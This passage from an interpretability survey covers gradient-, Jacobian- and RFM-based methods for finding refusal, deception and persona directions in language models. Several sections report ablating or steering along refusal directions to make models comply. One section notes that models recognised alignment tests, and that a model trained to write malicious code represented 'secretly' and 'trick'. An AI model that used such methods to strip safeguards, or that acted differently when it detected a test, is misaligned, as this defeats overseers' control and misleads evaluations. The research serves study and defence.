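1. Collect $M = 500$ prompts that cover the inputs of interest, which should be enough to estimate about ten eigenvalues.
2. Run the model on each prompt, and mark the activation at layer 16 and the last token before the reply as the variable to differentiate.
3. Compute the behaviour score, backpropagate it to the marked activation, and store the gradient $g_j$. The weights stay fixed, so their gradients are not needed.
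4. Stack the gradients into the matrix $G$ and take its SVD.
5. Keep the first $k$ left singular vectors, with signs taken from the average gradient.
6. Steer along these directions and ablate them on new prompts.

The weights take up 16 GB at two bytes each, and the 500 gradients take up only 8 MB at four bytes per number. A forward pass needs about two arithmetic operations per weight per token, or 1.6 trillion for a 100-token prompt. Backpropagating through the upper half of the model adds 0.8 trillion. All 500 prompts together need about $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ operations, which take 12 seconds on a processor that sustains $10^{14}$ per second. A difference of means on the same prompts would need a third as many operations, because each forward pass could stop at layer 16.

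Storage is a problem only if the experimenter keeps a gradient for every token position, since a million gradients would fill 16 GB at the width of Llama 3 8B. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2019) avoided storing every gradient in *Active Subspace of Neural Networks* by keeping a running sketch of $r$ columns. They took the SVD of the sketch and subtracted the smallest squared singular value from all the squared singular values. This set the last column to zero, and they put the next gradient there. With $r = 100$, the sketch would need 1.6 MB.

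The gradient at one position measures the effect of changing that activation alone. When steering adds the same vector $v$ at every position, as it often does, the slope is $v^{\top}\sum_t \nabla_{h_t} f$, so the gradients should be summed over positions before step 4.

### Scores that backpropagation can handle

For refusal, the cheapest score is the log-odds that the reply opens with a refusing token. If $p$ is the total probability of such tokens, the score is

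$$z = \log\frac{p}{1-p} .$$

Scoring a reply by its first token takes one forward pass and no generated text. But "I" opens both "I can't help with that" and "I'd be happy to", and some replies begin helpfully and refuse later. The first token rarely reveals deception or a persona shift.

Scoring a whole response by its log-likelihood avoids this problem. For a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, the score is $\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, and one backward pass computes the gradient of the whole sum. Much of that gradient reflects grammar and topic, so it helps to subtract the log-likelihood of a contrasting reply, for example by subtracting an honest answer's log-likelihood from a deceptive one's. The result still depends on the wording of both replies, and longer replies tend to have larger gradients unless the experimenter divides by length.

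A score can also be computed inside the model, by projecting a later activation onto a known direction. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* did this in Gemma-2-2b-it, a small chat model from Google, using a difference-of-means refusal direction at layer 15. The researchers took the gradient of this score at layer 5 and compared it with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few, often interpretable, directions. They used three harmless prompts that were close to being refused. For a prompt about hugging, the feature best aligned with the gradient represented sexual content. The top features included death and infectious disease for a prompt about testing a new bacterium, and scams for one about getting paid by a client. Adding such a feature made the model refuse and give reasons related to that feature.

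At layer 5, the features that raised the refusal score varied with the topic. This only suggests that it might take many directions to summarise an AGOP matrix over many topics at that layer, since the test used three prompts and no eigendecomposition. Using projection scores also assumes that the later direction is the right one. If the model can refuse without using that direction, the gradient does not capture the other mechanism.

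### Why log-odds work better than probability

The probability $p$ is an easy score to interpret, but its gradient can be very small. If $z$ is the logit of $p$, then $\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla z$, and the factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when $p$ is near 0 or 1. The AGOP matrix averages the outer products of these gradients, which squares the factor and makes the contribution of such examples even smaller.

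| Log-odds $z$ | Probability $p$ | Slope $p(1-p)$ | Squared slope, compared with $z = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 5.7 times smaller |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.0177 | 200 times smaller |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.000335 | 560,000 times smaller |

Suppose that 490 of the 500 prompts have log-odds of 8 or −8 and ten have log-odds of 0, with $\nabla z$ equally long on all of them. With probability as the score, the ten borderline prompts contribute more than 99.99% of the AGOP matrix's trace, so computing the other 490 gradients adds almost nothing to the matrix. With log-odds as the score, every prompt contributes equally to the trace.

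Favouring borderline prompts can be reasonable, because a small push changes what the model does on them. But it is better to select them on purpose and report the choice than to get them as a side effect of the score.

The gradient of a refusing token's log-likelihood, $\nabla \log p = (1-p)\nabla z$, keeps its full size when refusal is unlikely but nearly vanishes when the model already refuses. Log-odds remove the $(1-p)$ factor but do not prevent saturation inside the network. The researchers behind the refusal gradient suspected that even their projection score would be saturated on prompts that already trigger a refusal, leaving little signal in the gradient.

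### A judge's grade

For deception and persona, the natural score is often a grade that a person or another model gives to the finished reply. Backpropagation can't compute the gradient of this grade, because the reply consists of sampled, discrete tokens. But the expected grade is still a smooth function of the activation, and its gradient can be estimated with the score-function estimator, which is standard in reinforcement learning.

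Let $R(y)$ be the grade of reply $y$. The expected grade is $\bar R(h) = \sum_y p(y \mid h)\,R(y)$. A grade depends only on the text, so $h$ enters only through the probabilities. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$,

$$\nabla \bar R = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla p(y \mid h) = \sum_y p(y \mid h)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log p(y \mid h) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\,\nabla\log p(y \mid h)\right].$$

The experimenter samples $N$ replies, has each one graded, backpropagates the log-likelihood of each, and averages the gradients with the grades as weights. Subtracting a constant $b$ from the grades changes nothing on average, because $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log p] = \nabla\sum_y p = \nabla 1 = 0$, but a good choice reduces the noise:

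$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(R(y_i) - b\right)\nabla\log p(y_i \mid h).$$

For each reply, $b$ can be the mean grade of the other $N-1$ replies. Sampling 16 replies of 200 tokens to each of 500 prompts requires generating 1.6 million tokens, plus 8,000 grades and 8,000 backward passes.

This estimator has two drawbacks for an active subspace. An expected yes-or-no grade is a probability, so it saturates like one. For a one-token reply the formula reduces to $p(1-p)\nabla z$, and if all 16 replies get the same grade, $\hat g$ is exactly zero. The other problem is noise, which the outer product turns into a bias:

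$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g\hat g^{\top}] = gg^{\top} + \mathrm{Cov}(\hat g).$$

The covariance term shrinks with more replies per prompt, but not with more prompts. With few replies, the leading eigenvectors may describe the directions of greatest random variation in wording. One can correct for this by splitting the replies to each prompt into two independent halves, estimating $\hat g_a$ and $\hat g_b$ from them, and averaging $\frac12(\hat g_a\hat g_b^{\top} + \hat g_b\hat g_a^{\top})$ over prompts, since the expectation of this expression for each prompt is exactly $gg^{\top}$. The averaged matrix can have negative eigenvalues, and their size shows how much noise is left.

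### Why the last layer says little

At the last layer, we can work out the gradient by hand. Write $U$ for the matrix whose columns are the stored token vectors $u_k$. The loss on a refusing token $r$ is

$$-\log p_r = -u_r^{\top}h + \log\sum_k e^{u_k^{\top}h}, \qquad\text{with gradient}\qquad -u_r + \sum_k p_k u_k = -u_r + Up .$$

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, writes this as $-w_r + Wp$. It is the average vector of the tokens that the model expected, minus the vector of the refusing token. (Most models also normalise the final activation first, which multiplies the gradient by one more matrix.)

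Every last-layer gradient is therefore a combination of token vectors, and if all the refusals open with the same token $r$, its vector $u_r$ appears in every gradient. If the behaviour score is the difference between the output scores of $r$ and a complying token $c$, the gradient is $u_r - u_c$ on every prompt. The active subspace is then a single line, which we could compute from the output matrix without running a prompt. It only reflects which words count as refusing, not how the model comes to produce them.

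At an earlier layer $\ell$, the gradient is $J^{\top}(-u_r + Up)$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the final activation with respect to the activation at layer $\ell$. $J$ depends on the prompt because attention patterns and feed-forward units respond to the input. This dependence makes earlier layers informative, since if $J$ were the same for every prompt, the earlier subspace would be the same set of token vectors after one linear transformation.

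Labunets fitted a single linear map from the layer-15 gradients to the layer-7 gradients of a small model, using 80 prompts. The map had a relative error of 0.59, although the 20 source directions it used held 99.8% of the layer-15 gradients' squared size. It therefore failed to capture about a third of the layer-7 gradients' squared size, even on the prompts used for fitting.

### Refusal gradients in OLMo 2

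No published study appears to take the eigenvectors of a model's own output gradients for all three of refusal, deception and persona shifts. Studies of refusal subspaces often start from activations instead. For example, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) applies PCA, SVD or clustering to them. The closest match to this gradient method is Labunets's August 2026 study, which covers only refusal. It used OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per activation.

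Labunets looked to training to explain why refusal depends on so few directions. The analysis subtracts the mean activation on benign prompts from the activation on each harmful prompt. The average of these differences is the usual difference-of-means refusal direction, and their variation around that average defines a refusal subspace. If refusal training created this geometry, small training steps should move activations in the same directions.

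To test this, Labunets took one tiny training step per prompt on the loss for the first token of the reply, recorded how the activation changed, and restored the weights. The replies were the model's own refusals, the compliant replies it gave when its refusal direction was ablated, or random English words. The activation change is approximately $-\eta KK^{\top}g$, where $\eta$ is the step size, $K$ is the matrix of derivatives of the activation with respect to the weights, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. The main comparison is between the refusal directions and these activation changes, rather than raw gradients.

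- **Mean direction.** Steps towards refusals moved activations along the refusal direction, and steps towards either of the other kinds of reply moved them the opposite way. This was clear at layer 7 and partial at layer 15.
- **Other directions.** At layer 15, the directions from refusal steps overlapped with the refusal subspace more than the controls did, on every dataset. At layer 7 the overlap was lower and depended more on the dataset than on the kind of reply.
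- **Stable rank.** The activation changes and the refusal differences both had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, from 60 prompts.

At layer 7, the leading singular direction of the activation changes had an average absolute cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction over seven datasets. This is well above chance, since two random directions in 2,048 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, but only about 31% of the singular direction's squared length lies along the refusal direction. The singular direction also had a cosine of 0.96 with the plain average of the changes. In this setting, the SVD added almost nothing to a simple average, and slopes that cancel between prompts were a minor part of the leading direction.

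Labunets tested control by ablating the difference-of-means direction and did not ablate the singular directions. The study therefore doesn't show whether the gradient directions control refusal, or whether they do so better than a difference of means. The overlap at layer 7 was only weakly specific, which is a reason for doubt because that layer was among those where ablating the refusal direction had the largest effect.

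#### Varied refusal openings

Labunets traced the low stable rank to the fact that refusals tend to start with the same words. Take $N$ refusals and record the first token of each in a matrix $E$, with one row per refusal and a single 1 in the column of its token. Then $E^{\top}E$ is diagonal and holds the count $c_k$ of each token, so the singular values of $E$ are $\sqrt{c_k}$ and

$$\text{stable rank of } E = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k}.$$

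The stable rank is 1 if 80 refusals all begin with "I", and 16 if they are spread evenly over 16 openings. The last-layer gradients are $E$ and the model's predictions combined and multiplied by the token vectors, so they should retain some of this variety.

Labunets paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals drawn from pools of 1 to 16 openings, without changing the model. The stable rank of the raw gradients rose overall at layers 7 to 15 as the pool grew. At the last layer it soon levelled off, because the model's predictions stayed the same whatever the target. The stable rank was on average 2.3 times higher at layer 7 than at layer 15. Part of the rise comes from the setup itself, since each opening is a different token and so gives a different score to differentiate.

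Fine-tuning gave stronger evidence. Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with each copy using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. Labunets compared the copies at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the time. Those trained on more varied openings had activation differences of higher stable rank, and ablating the single difference-of-means direction removed fewer of their refusals. Over the whole of training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16. Subsets of prompts chosen for varied refusals in the original model showed the same tendency, but the refusal rate changed only slightly.

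The small number of refusal directions may partly reflect repetitive training data, and developers could make refusal harder to remove by varying that data. Labunets doubts that variety alone would be a complete defence, and did not test ablating several directions at once. With the active subspace method, an experimenter who scores only one opening may find only one direction because of that scoring choice. Repeating the analysis with several openings is an easy way to check for this.

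### Gradients of everything the model outputs

Cui and colleagues applied the same mathematics to a neural network without singling out a behaviour. They studied VGG-19, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They took the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to a hidden layer and counted the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues made up 95% of the total. A few dozen were enough in layers with up to tens of thousands of neurons. They then replaced the later layers with a polynomial in these few coordinates and retrained, which gave a network with 24 times fewer parameters.

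In a separate experiment, Cui and colleagues looked for a single perturbation that would make the classifier mislabel many images. They moved along the leading direction, tried both signs, and recomputed the direction after each step because the loss is not linear. Their success rate was around 20% higher than existing methods achieved. Active subspaces can therefore control a classifier, although a network that sorts pictures into ten classes has far less to represent than a language model.

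For a function with many outputs, the natural generalisation is to add up the AGOP matrices of all of them. If $F$ has Jacobian $J$, then

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla F_i\,\nabla F_i^{\top}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[J^{\top}J\right],$$

and the eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of all the Jacobians stacked on top of one another. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, used this to look for the features that one layer passes to the next. They first rescaled the activations so that every remaining direction had variance 1, and then took the SVD of the stacked layer-to-layer Jacobians.

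On a small CIFAR-10 network, the method isolated a single direction that separated animals from vehicles with an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the network's own output. Setting this feature to its average value for the true category raised the network's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, so the direction causally affected its predictions. On the language model GPT2-small, the method had no substantial advantage over PCA. Its first four directions tracked token position, and most of the others were hard to interpret. This might be expected when the score covers everything the model does, because position affects nearly all of the model's computations and refusal affects few. Finding the directions for a particular behaviour therefore requires a score specific to that behaviour.

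#### Jacobians of single prompts

Jacobian methods have worked better when the prompt itself brings out the behaviour. *Power Steering* describes steering along the right singular vectors of the Jacobian between an early and a late layer, computed on one prompt. Building the full Jacobian would take too much compute, but repeated multiplication by $J^{\top}J$ converges to its leading singular vectors. Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, say this takes about 15 forward passes per pair of layers.

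On a prompt that Qwen3-8B normally refuses, the leading singular vectors from several layers each made the model comply. So did several orthogonal vectors from a single pair of layers. On open-ended prompts, such as requests for stories or code, the vectors mostly changed style and format. The behaviour that dominates the Jacobian therefore seems to be whichever one the prompt leaves undetermined.

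In Qwen3-14B, the singular vectors changed answers about accepting shutdown or correction roughly as much as MELBO, which finds a steering vector by nonlinear optimisation. Both changed answers more than a difference of means did, but they also caused more unclear answers at high steering strengths. The comparison is biased towards these two methods because the experimenter picked the best of 12 vectors from each, based on their effect on the output scores.

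These results conflict with an earlier negative report. A researcher who had trained steering vectors by nonlinear optimisation also tried a shortcut, using the first few eigenvectors of the objective's Hessian, its matrix of second derivatives. On one harmful prompt in Qwen-1.8B, these eigenvectors did nothing interesting at any strength. The objective was the squared change in a later layer's activations. For a small push $\theta$ this is $\lVert J\theta\rVert^2$, so the Hessian is $2J^{\top}J$ and its eigenvectors are the same singular vectors that worked in the Qwen3 models. The difference in results must come from the model, the prompt, the layers or the number of vectors tried. In *Power Steering*, lower-ranked vectors sometimes had the largest effect on the output, so testing only the first few could easily miss them.

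#### Jacobian lenses

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averages the Jacobian itself, not its outer product:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t ,$$

over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of a position $t$ and a later or equal position $t'$. Multiplying by the output matrix gives one vector per token, which is approximately the average gradient of that token's present and future output score. The vector for "sorry", for instance, points where a push tends to make the model more likely to write "sorry" at some point.

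The lens therefore loses the covariance term of the AGOP matrix, along with any direction whose effects cancel across prompts. The Anthropic researchers averaged on purpose, to separate a general disposition to mention a concept from the concept's use in one context. The lens also does not yield a small subspace, since there are more tokens than dimensions and their vectors may span the whole residual stream. However, only a small number of token vectors are strongly active at once.

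Average gradients can still help find representations involved in safety-relevant behaviour. In alignment tests, the lens sometimes revealed words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the model's activations, a sign that the model had recognised the test. Ablating these representations could lead to malicious behaviour not seen before. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens revealed "secretly" and "trick".

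One can also take the SVD of the averaged Jacobian. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), its right singular vectors are the directions the model reads, and its left singular vectors are the directions it writes. *An Exploration of the J-Lens*, an unfinished analysis of the base model Gemma-4-31B, shows that the ranking of directions depends heavily on how their effects are measured. When it measured effects by the length of the change in the final activation, a few directions dominated, but steering along them did almost nothing. The model's last normalisation step scales some coordinates down about 30 times more than others, so large changes in those coordinates barely affect the output.

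The author then ranked directions by how much they changed the probabilities of likely tokens. At layer 30, the strongest direction shifted the implied writer between British, personal storytelling and business language. This resembles a persona direction, though the model has no assistant character.

### Side effects of a steep direction

A gradient points where the score rises fastest per unit of distance in activation space, but distance is a poor measure of how much a push disturbs the model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, replace it with the change in the model's next-token predictions. For a small push $\delta$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions is about $\frac12\delta^{\top}F\delta$, with

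$$F = J^{\top}HJ, \qquad H = \sum_i p_i\,(u_i - \bar u)(u_i - \bar u)^{\top}, \qquad \bar u = \sum_i p_i u_i .$$

The gradient of $\log p_i$ with respect to the activation is $J^{\top}(u_i - \bar u)$, so $F$ is another average gradient outer product, the mean of $\nabla\log p_i\,\nabla\log p_i^{\top}$ over the tokens the model might produce next. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions that change the output most, regardless of how it changes.

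If $q$ is the gradient of the behaviour score, the push that changes the score by a given amount with the least divergence is proportional to $F^{-1}q$, after adding a small multiple of the identity to make $F$ invertible. Suppose $q = (1, 1)$ and $F$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. Raising the score by 1 with a push along $q$ takes $(0.5, 0.5)$, which gives a divergence of 12.6. The push $(0.01, 0.99)$ raises the score by the same amount but gives a divergence of 0.5.

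Wang and colleagues tested this on verb forms, such as turning "run" into "runs". For the same change in verb form, stepping along the raw gradient disturbed unrelated words a median of 1.3 times as much as their correction did in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 times as much in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times as much in Qwen3-8B. They did not test refusal, deception or persona.

The approximation behind $F$ is accurate for small pushes. Picozzi (2026) compared predicted and measured divergences in 99 cases across 11 models in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, and the median ratio was 1.000, with a range of 0.95 to 1.22. Picozzi also averaged the matrix over reference prompts to get updates that worked on unseen prompts and changed the reference text less than ordinary steering did. The result on unseen prompts matters for an active subspace because it is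 also meant to be reused on new prompts.

Picozzi's argument about coordinates is more awkward for the method. If someone multiplied all activations at a layer by an invertible matrix $A$ and undid this in the next layer, the model would behave exactly as before. The gradients, however, would become $A^{-\top}g$, and the AGOP matrix would have different eigenvectors that in general do not correspond to the old ones. The ratio

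$$\frac{v^{\top}Cv}{v^{\top}Fv},$$

the mean squared slope of the behaviour per unit of disturbance, does not have this problem, because both halves stay the same when $v$ changes to $Av$. An experimenter could rank directions by it instead, after averaging $F$ over prompts and leaving out directions where it is nearly zero. Even then, some of the steepest directions may lead to activations that no text produces. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) splits the Jacobian into directions along the surface on which activations lie and directions that leave it, and the gradient of a behaviour score can have a large component in either.

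## Taking gradients of a trained classifier with recursive feature machines

In the version of the active subspace method that researchers apply most often to language models, they differentiate a classifier instead of the language model. They store activations from labelled prompts, train the classifier to predict the labels from those activations, and compute the classifier's AGOP matrix. This requires no backward passes through the language model, and the labels can be anything a person or program can assign, including a judge's grade, which requires thousands of backward passes when used as a behaviour score.

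The classifier is usually a recursive feature machine (RFM), a nonlinear model that Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole, Pandit and Belkin published in 2024. A linear probe is unsuitable because its gradient is the same weight vector at every input.

### The algorithm

An RFM makes its predictions by comparing a new activation with the labelled ones. It measures their similarity with the Laplace kernel,

$$K_M(h,h') = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sqrt{(h-h')^{\top}M\,(h-h')}\right),$$

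which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $L$ sets how fast it falls. $M$ is now a $d \times d$ matrix (not a number of samples) that sets how much each direction counts towards the distance. With the identity matrix, the distance is the ordinary one. If an eigenvector of $M$ has eigenvalue 4, differences along it count double, and if it has eigenvalue 0, they don't count.

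Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, describe the procedure for activations $h_1,\dots,h_n$ from one layer, with labels $y_i$ of 1 or 0:

1. Start with $M = I$.
2. Fit the predictor $\hat f(h) = \sum_i a_i K_M(h,h_i)$ by kernel ridge regression. The coefficients are $a = (K + \kappa I)^{-1}y$, where $K$ holds the similarities between all pairs of examples and $\kappa$ is a small penalty.
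3. Compute the gradient of $\hat f$ at every $h_i$, and let the AGOP matrix of these gradients be the new $M$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $T$ rounds.
5. Take the leading eigenvectors of the final $M$. Reverse any eigenvector $v$ for which $v^{\top}h_i$ correlates negatively with $y_i$.

Steps 2 and 3 alone would be the older statistical approach of fitting a kernel model and differentiating it. Repeating them helps because irrelevant coordinates can dominate ordinary distance in thousands of dimensions. Suppose two activations differ by 2 in the one coordinate that determines the label, and the other 4,095 coordinates are independent noise with variance 1. The squared distance is then about $4 + 8{,}190$, so the relevant coordinate contributes 0.05% of it. If the first round reduces the weight of the noise coordinates in $M$ to 0.0001, the squared distance becomes about $4 + 0.8$, and the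 relevant coordinate contributes 83%. The next fit can then compare examples mainly by the relevant coordinate. The repetition can also amplify a mistake if the first fit emphasises the wrong direction.

An RFM can find directions that the difference of means and a linear probe both miss. For example, suppose four activations differ only in their first two coordinates. Those at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ have the label $+1$, and those at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ have the label $-1$. Both classes have their mean at the origin, so the difference of means is zero, and the best linear probe has zero weights. In the first round of an RFM, the gradient at $(1,1)$ is a multiple of $(1,1)$, the gradient at $(1,-1)$ is a multiple of $(1,-1)$, and all four gradients have the same length. Their AGOP matrix is a multiple of the identity in this plane and zero everywhere else, so the RFM finds both directions.

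As with $x_1x_2$, neither sign is right for these directions, and the correlation in step 5 is exactly zero for all of them.

### Settings and cost

The bandwidth $L$ sets how far a labelled example's influence reaches. If $L$ is very small, each example affects only its immediate neighbourhood, and the gradients reflect whichever examples happen to lie closest together. A large $L$ gives a smoother predictor that draws on all the examples. The penalty $\kappa$ controls how closely the predictor fits the labels. When $\kappa$ is near zero, the predictor reproduces every label, including wrong ones, and larger values smooth them out. Running more rounds concentrates $M$ on fewer directions.

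These settings interact, because multiplying $M$ by four has the same effect as halving $L$. Step 3 changes both the size and shape of $M$, so the effective bandwidth changes from round to round unless the code rescales $M$. This may be one reason Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found the solution sensitive to its settings and hard to tune. Winninger often ended up with $T = 6$, $L = 30$ and a penalty of 0.001.

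In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) ran eight rounds at each layer and searched over six bandwidths from 0.2 to 1,000 and five penalties from 0.001 to 10. These settings combine to give 30 fits per layer, or 960 for a model with 32 layers. They and Winninger both chose settings by how well the classifier predicted held-out labels. The search therefore optimises detection, regardless of how well the directions steer the model.

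Winninger fit recursive feature machines in seconds on a laptop's graphics processor. *Refusal Cone Optimization*, an alternative that finds a subspace by gradient descent through the language model, took hours on the same laptop. For $n = 1{,}000$ examples of $d = 5{,}000$ numbers each, Winninger estimates that the kernel matrix takes $n^2d$, or about $5 \times 10^9$, operations and says this dominates the computation. An eigendecomposition, which scales as $d^3$, would take 25 times as many operations at these sizes, but it can be avoided by taking the SVD of the $n$ stacked gradients, as in the direct method.

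### The rank trap

An RFM can never recover a direction that $M$ has lost. To see why, differentiate the predictor. With $r_i = \sqrt{(h-h_i)^{\top}M(h-h_i)}$,

$$\nabla\hat f(h) = -\frac{1}{L}\,M\sum_i a_i\,K_M(h,h_i)\,\frac{h-h_i}{r_i} = M\,s(h),$$

where $s(h)$ collects everything to the right of $M$, along with the factor $-1/L$. (The kernel has a kink at zero distance, so at a training example we leave out the term for the example itself.) Every gradient is $M$ times some vector, and the next matrix is

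$$M_{\text{new}} = M\left(\frac1n\sum_i s(h_i)\,s(h_i)^{\top}\right)M .$$

If $Mu = 0$ for some direction $u$, then $M_{\text{new}}u = 0$, so the rank of $M$ can fall but not rise from one round to the next.

Starting from a linear probe prevents the algorithm from finding any new direction, even if the probe already classifies well. If $M = ww^{\top}$, where $w$ is the probe's direction, the distance between two activations depends only on their values of $w^{\top}h$. Every gradient is then a multiple of $w$, and the new $M$ is again a multiple of $ww^{\top}$, so the algorithm returns $w$ after any number of rounds.

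This can happen even when the classifier is highly accurate. In the example with four activations, if we start with $w = (0.71, 0.71)$, the two positive examples lie at $1.41$ and $-1.41$ along $w$, and both negative ones lie at 0. A nonlinear function of the position along $w$ can therefore classify all four correctly, even though $M$ has missed one of the plane's two dimensions.

A full-rank matrix can come close to the same failure. Suppose $M$ has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01 along two directions, and $s(h)$ is about equally large along both. Because $M$ appears twice in the formula, the new eigenvalues are in the ratio 1 to 0.0001. Unless $s(h)$ is much larger along the weaker direction, that direction's eigenvalue soon becomes too small to affect the numerical result.

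Starting from the identity avoids that problem in the first round, but it limits which directions the method can find. With $M = I$, each gradient is a combination of differences between training activations. The differences from $n$ prompts span at most $n-1$ dimensions, so 400 prompts can never yield a direction outside a 399-dimensional subspace of the activation space. If five directions are enough, this limit matters little unless the prompts all resemble one another.

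### Winninger's starting matrix and moving average

Winninger reports that an RFM started from the identity could be unstable on language-model activations, mostly when it failed to pick up the main direction in the first few rounds. The proposed remedy is to begin with a mixture of what a linear probe has learned and where the activations vary:

$$M_0 = \beta\,ww^{\top} + (1-\beta)\,\Sigma_{10} .$$

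Here $w$ is the probe's weight vector, $\Sigma_{10}$ is the covariance matrix of the activations cut down to its ten leading eigenvectors, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the probe and covariance terms. The probe term supplies the main direction from the start, and the covariance term keeps the rank above one.

The second change is to replace $M$ gradually:

$$M_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)M_t + \gamma\,\widehat M_{t+1},$$

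where $\widehat M_{t+1}$ is the newly computed AGOP matrix and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. This counteracts the squaring of small eigenvalues. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the eigenvalue of 0.01 in the example above would fall to about 0.005 in one round instead of 0.0001, which leaves later rounds time to build it up again if it helps to predict the labels.

The evidence for these changes is thin. Winninger compared starting matrices on four layers of one model, Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, and does not claim that the chosen one is best. The rank trap also limits this starting matrix. Its rank is at most 11, and the moving average adds nothing outside its range, so the algorithm can only return combinations of the probe direction and the ten directions in which the activations vary most. A second refusal direction could well have low variance, since the activations have thousands of dimensions, and this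 starting matrix would then rule it out.

Keeping only the ten leading covariance directions could matter in practice for Winninger's data. A linear probe often exceeds 99% accuracy on English-only sets of harmful and harmless prompts, which leaves a nonlinear classifier little to improve, so Winninger mixed prompts in English, French, Chinese and Japanese. Some of the ten directions probably separate the languages rather than anything related to harm. Raising the number of directions from 10 to 100 would be a simple test of whether the cut-off matters. Winninger also ablated up to five of the directions found with this method, and in the larger models the refusal rate fell further with several than with one.

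### Detection with features from many layers

Beaglehole and colleagues used RFMs both to detect concepts and to steer models. They ran texts through instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, took the activations at each text's last token, and trained a separate RFM for each layer. They then projected each activation onto the leading eigenvectors for its layer, joined each text's projections from all layers into one short vector, and trained a second predictor on these vectors. With two directions per layer, a 32-layer model would give a vector of 64 numbers.

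The researchers kept one eigenvector for toxic messages, two for harmful agent requests, untruthful statements and most hallucination data, three for another hallucination benchmark, and six where there were six classes. When the second predictor was linear, they kept only one per layer.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on three tasks. HaluEval contains correct and hallucinated answers to questions. The transfer task tests directions found from those questions on more general replies. AgentHarm contains requests to AI agents, some of them harmful. The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged examples that were flagged correctly) and recall (the share of examples that should have been flagged and were). A perfect score is 1.

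| Classifier | HaluEval, accuracy | Transfer, accuracy | Transfer, F1 | AgentHarm, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *All layers* | | | | |
| RFM, then RFM | 93.8% | 83.7% | 0.720 | 0.689 |
| RFM, then linear regression | 93.7% | 84.6% | 0.721 | 0.815 |
| Linear regression twice | 92.9% | 84.0% | 0.711 | 0.798 |
| Logistic regression twice | 93.5% | 81.8% | 0.638 | 0.720 |
| *Best single layer* | | | | |
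| RFM | 91.6% | 82.0% | 0.669 | 0.814 |
| Linear regression | 92.0% | 78.6% | 0.617 | 0.783 |
| Logistic regression | 92.8% | 71.0% | 0.244 | 0.564 |

On HaluEval itself, RFMs scored 0.3 percentage points higher than logistic probes, about as much as the scores varied between random splits of the data. At a single layer, the logistic probe did better. Nonlinear features are hardly necessary when the test examples resemble the training examples.

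RFMs have a clearer advantage on the transfer task, at least at a single layer. The logistic probe's 71.0% accuracy is only a few points above what a detector could score by flagging nothing. LLM-Check, an older method, reached 67.3% accuracy on this task with an F1 score of only 0.025, so about two thirds of the replies must be free of hallucinations. But accuracy and F1 both depend on the detector's threshold, and the probe's direction may have transferred better than these scores suggest if its threshold transferred poorly.

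Using all layers removes most of the gap. Two rounds of linear regression reached 84.0% on the transfer task, against 84.6% for the best combination with an RFM. That combination used a single eigenvector per layer, so this result doesn't support the idea that detecting a hallucination requires several directions per layer. On AgentHarm, too, the version with one direction per layer did better than the one with two, although the versions also used different second predictors.

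The results on the other benchmarks are similar. For untruthful statements, single-layer RFMs on Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 score of 0.909, and linear and logistic regression both had 0.907. For toxic messages, linear regression at both stages had the highest score on the same model. Beaglehole and colleagues compared eight classifiers built on RFMs and ordinary regression. Many of the winning combinations included an RFM, but the winner changed from one dataset to the next.

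For comparison, they also prompted GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, to judge the same texts, and it scored 65.2% on HaluEval. This comparison favours the detectors, which were trained on thousands of labelled examples from the benchmark and could learn any difference between its two kinds of answer, including style.

### Steering hundreds of concepts

To steer a model, Beaglehole and colleagues used only the leading eigenvector at each layer, adding it to the activations at every token position in nearly all layers at once. These additions accumulate because the residual stream is a running sum. If the vectors at 31 layers all pointed the same way, a push of 0.6 at each would add up to 18.6. Successful steering therefore shows that the vectors control the output together, but not how much the direction at any one layer contributes.

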